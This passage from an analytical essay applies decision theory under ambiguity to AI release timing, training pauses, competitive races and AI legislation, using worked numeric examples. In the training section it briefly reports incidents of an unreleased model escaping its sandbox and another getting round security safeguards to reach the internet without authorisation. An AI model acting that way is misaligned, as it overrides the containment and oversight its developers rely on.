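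Bostrom includes imperfect tests in one of his models. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. The average risk is 50%. Leaving aside any safety progress, a single pass lowers it to 20%, because very dangerous systems rarely pass. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In most cases the expected delay is short.

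Bostrom's equal weights are a Bayesian prior. Suppose someone instead follows the maxmin rule, and their set of priors includes one that puts all its weight on a 99% risk. They would learn nothing from a passed test, because prior-by-prior updating leaves that prior unchanged. They would also refuse to launch under Bostrom's simple comparison of life expectancies, because 99% is above the limit of 97%. If the highest risk they considered possible were 95%, they would prefer an immediate launch to none at all. The decision can therefore depend entirely on the upper end of the range, where evidence is weakest.

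### What rivals would do anyway

A reckless competitor is a reason to hurry only if hurrying would stop it or protect people from it. People who oppose delay often argue that somebody else will build dangerous AI first, but in the release example only the extra danger that waiting creates counts against waiting. Suppose others have a 3% chance of causing the loss whether or not the laboratory releases its system. With p at 0.02, releasing now is worth −0.04 and waiting is worth 0.26, so the laboratory waits.

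A rival's system may be dangerous for the same technical reason as the laboratory's own. Suppose the rival has an even chance of releasing a similar, untested system while the laboratory waits, so q is half of p. With p at 0.02, waiting is worth 0.67 and releasing now is worth 0.58. If p may be as high as 0.06, waiting is worth 0.22 and releasing now is worth −0.26. More ambiguity about the technology therefore still favours waiting, although it also makes the rival look more dangerous. Ambiguity about the rival's conduct can favour releasing now. If p is known to be 0.02 but the rival's chance of releasing may be as high as 1, waiting is worth only 0.46, less than the 0.58 from releasing now, so the laboratory releases at once.

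*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses real options theory to study a race to build AI as capable as people. The risk of catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. Suppose that if a laboratory waits, a rival will certainly release an equally dangerous system. If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.06, the laboratory's expected loss from catastrophe is 1.2 whether it waits or not. The laboratory's choice then depends only on what it gains by being first or second, and it prefers to be first. Ambiguity about p would not change this, because both options have the same worst case.

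*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that pausing can be a state's best response to its rival when the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold, which depends on the gap between their capabilities. Whether that risk is 5% or 15% could therefore determine whether a state races. However, one side's pause can reduce the danger only if the other side will not create the same danger later.

### Training a larger model

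Training a model looks like buying an option, because the laboratory does not have to release the model. Bostrom often favours reaching the required capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

In August 2026, however, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both incidents happened without a public release. In the release example, with p at 0.02 and a perfect test, a 4.2%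 chance of a loss of 20 during the test would reduce the value of the finished system to zero, before counting the cost of training it.

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its developers intend, and to protect its weights from theft. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic could not take the copy back.

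Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, which made up for part of the lost time.

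A Bayesian with no doubt about the size of the risk would also wait if waiting made a system safer, so these pauses are not evidence that the companies are averse to ambiguity. In the release example, suppose there is no test, q is zero, and one period of work reduces p from 0.02 to 0.01. Waiting is then worth 0.71, more than the 0.58 from releasing now.

The same reasoning limits how long the delay should last. If delay creates a 5% chance per year that others cause the loss, and the other figures in the original example stay the same, six weeks of waiting adds a risk of about 0.6%. This is well below the 1.4% at which the laboratory stops waiting. The added risk would pass 1.4% after between three and four months. A longer pause would require larger safety gains or less danger from rivals.

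### Deciding when a pause or a test is over

Anthropic planned to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the standard Anthropic has to meet, and that the company decides for itself when it is satisfied. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably delayed the training, because it had already told investors so in a document where false statements carry legal risk.

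Similar problems arise when a laboratory decides whether to release a model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. Near the end of such a delay, commercial pressure may lead a company to accept weak evidence of safety. A company that dislikes ambiguity could also keep asking for one more test, as the biotech company did in the model of Auster and colleagues.

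Both errors are easier to avoid if the company sets the standard before it sees the results. The biotech company did better with a binding deadline. For a dangerous AI system, a deadline alone would be a poor rule, because it would require release even if the tests went badly. A better rule would state which results permit release, which require more work, and what happens if the tests are still inconclusive at the deadline.

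In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for each level of capability before moving to the next. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Progress would depend on evidence instead of a date, but the plan would work only if people could measure both capability and safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate the proposed measure of capability differently, which makes comparisons hard.

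In Buhai's model, the company briefly stops publishing before a major release, so the public may learn least just before the step that is hardest to reverse. This is another reason for outside checks. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

### A law that is hard to repeal

Legislators face a different irreversible choice. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants limits on the overall pace of development and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. For example, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with exceptions for safety and security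 work.

A law can remove a danger that no laboratory can remove alone. In the release example with a q of 0.03, each laboratory releases immediately because it fears the others. If a law made every laboratory test first, q would fall to zero and waiting would be worth 0.88 instead of 0.26. A voluntary agreement might have the same effect, but UA.News notes that competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as illegal collusion. If foreign developers ignored the law, much of the danger would remain.

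The law's drawbacks may also be ambiguous. It could delay valuable medicines or protect large companies from smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that favour it. As with pollution policy, the maxmin rule favours acting sooner if the harm is more ambiguous and later if the law's drawbacks are.

Bewley's rule, which keeps the status quo unless a change is better under every distribution in the set, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change. Suppose that p may be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06 and q anywhere from 0 to 0.03. Releasing now is better if p is 0.02 and q is 0.03, while waiting is better if p is 0.06. Neither choice is better under every distribution, so the rule keeps a system on hold if it is already on hold and releases it if release is already scheduled. Much of the dispute over AI laws is about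 whether the status quo should be that developers may proceed until somebody proves danger or that they must wait until they prove safety.

Legislators can make the choice less irreversible by giving the law an expiry date or letting a regulator adjust its thresholds as evidence arrives. Amodei argues that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. This would preserve the option to add restrictions but not the option to remove them. A federal maximum would do the opposite. Legislators who expect to learn more about both the danger of AI and the costs of regulation have a reason to keep both options.

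### How long to slow down

Amodei thinks stopping AI development completely is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes AI can be built safely, its benefits are great, and authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. Altman and Brockman also want to keep building more capable AI, which they believe is speeding up science and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used for training, does not think the industry needs to slow down.

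In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's plan does not go far enough. The AI Futures Project, for which he writes, believes making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, the group would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

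Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. By contrast, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

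Ambiguity aversion does not settle this dispute, just as it did not settle the one over climate policy. Supporters of a long pause fear that alignment is much harder than companies expect. Opponents fear that a less careful rival will take the lead, or that people will die of diseases that AI could have cured. Someone who applies the maxmin rule to only one side's fears has already chosen that side's answer.

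An agreement that rivals could verify would protect the value of waiting, just as the customer's contract protected the value of building the factory. In the release example with p at 0.02, reducing the highest possible q from 0.03 to 0.01 raises the value of waiting from 0.26 to 0.67, so the laboratory waits. Amodei and Lifland both want cooperation with China, but Lifland thinks that very low risk probably requires it, and he reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States may be enough.
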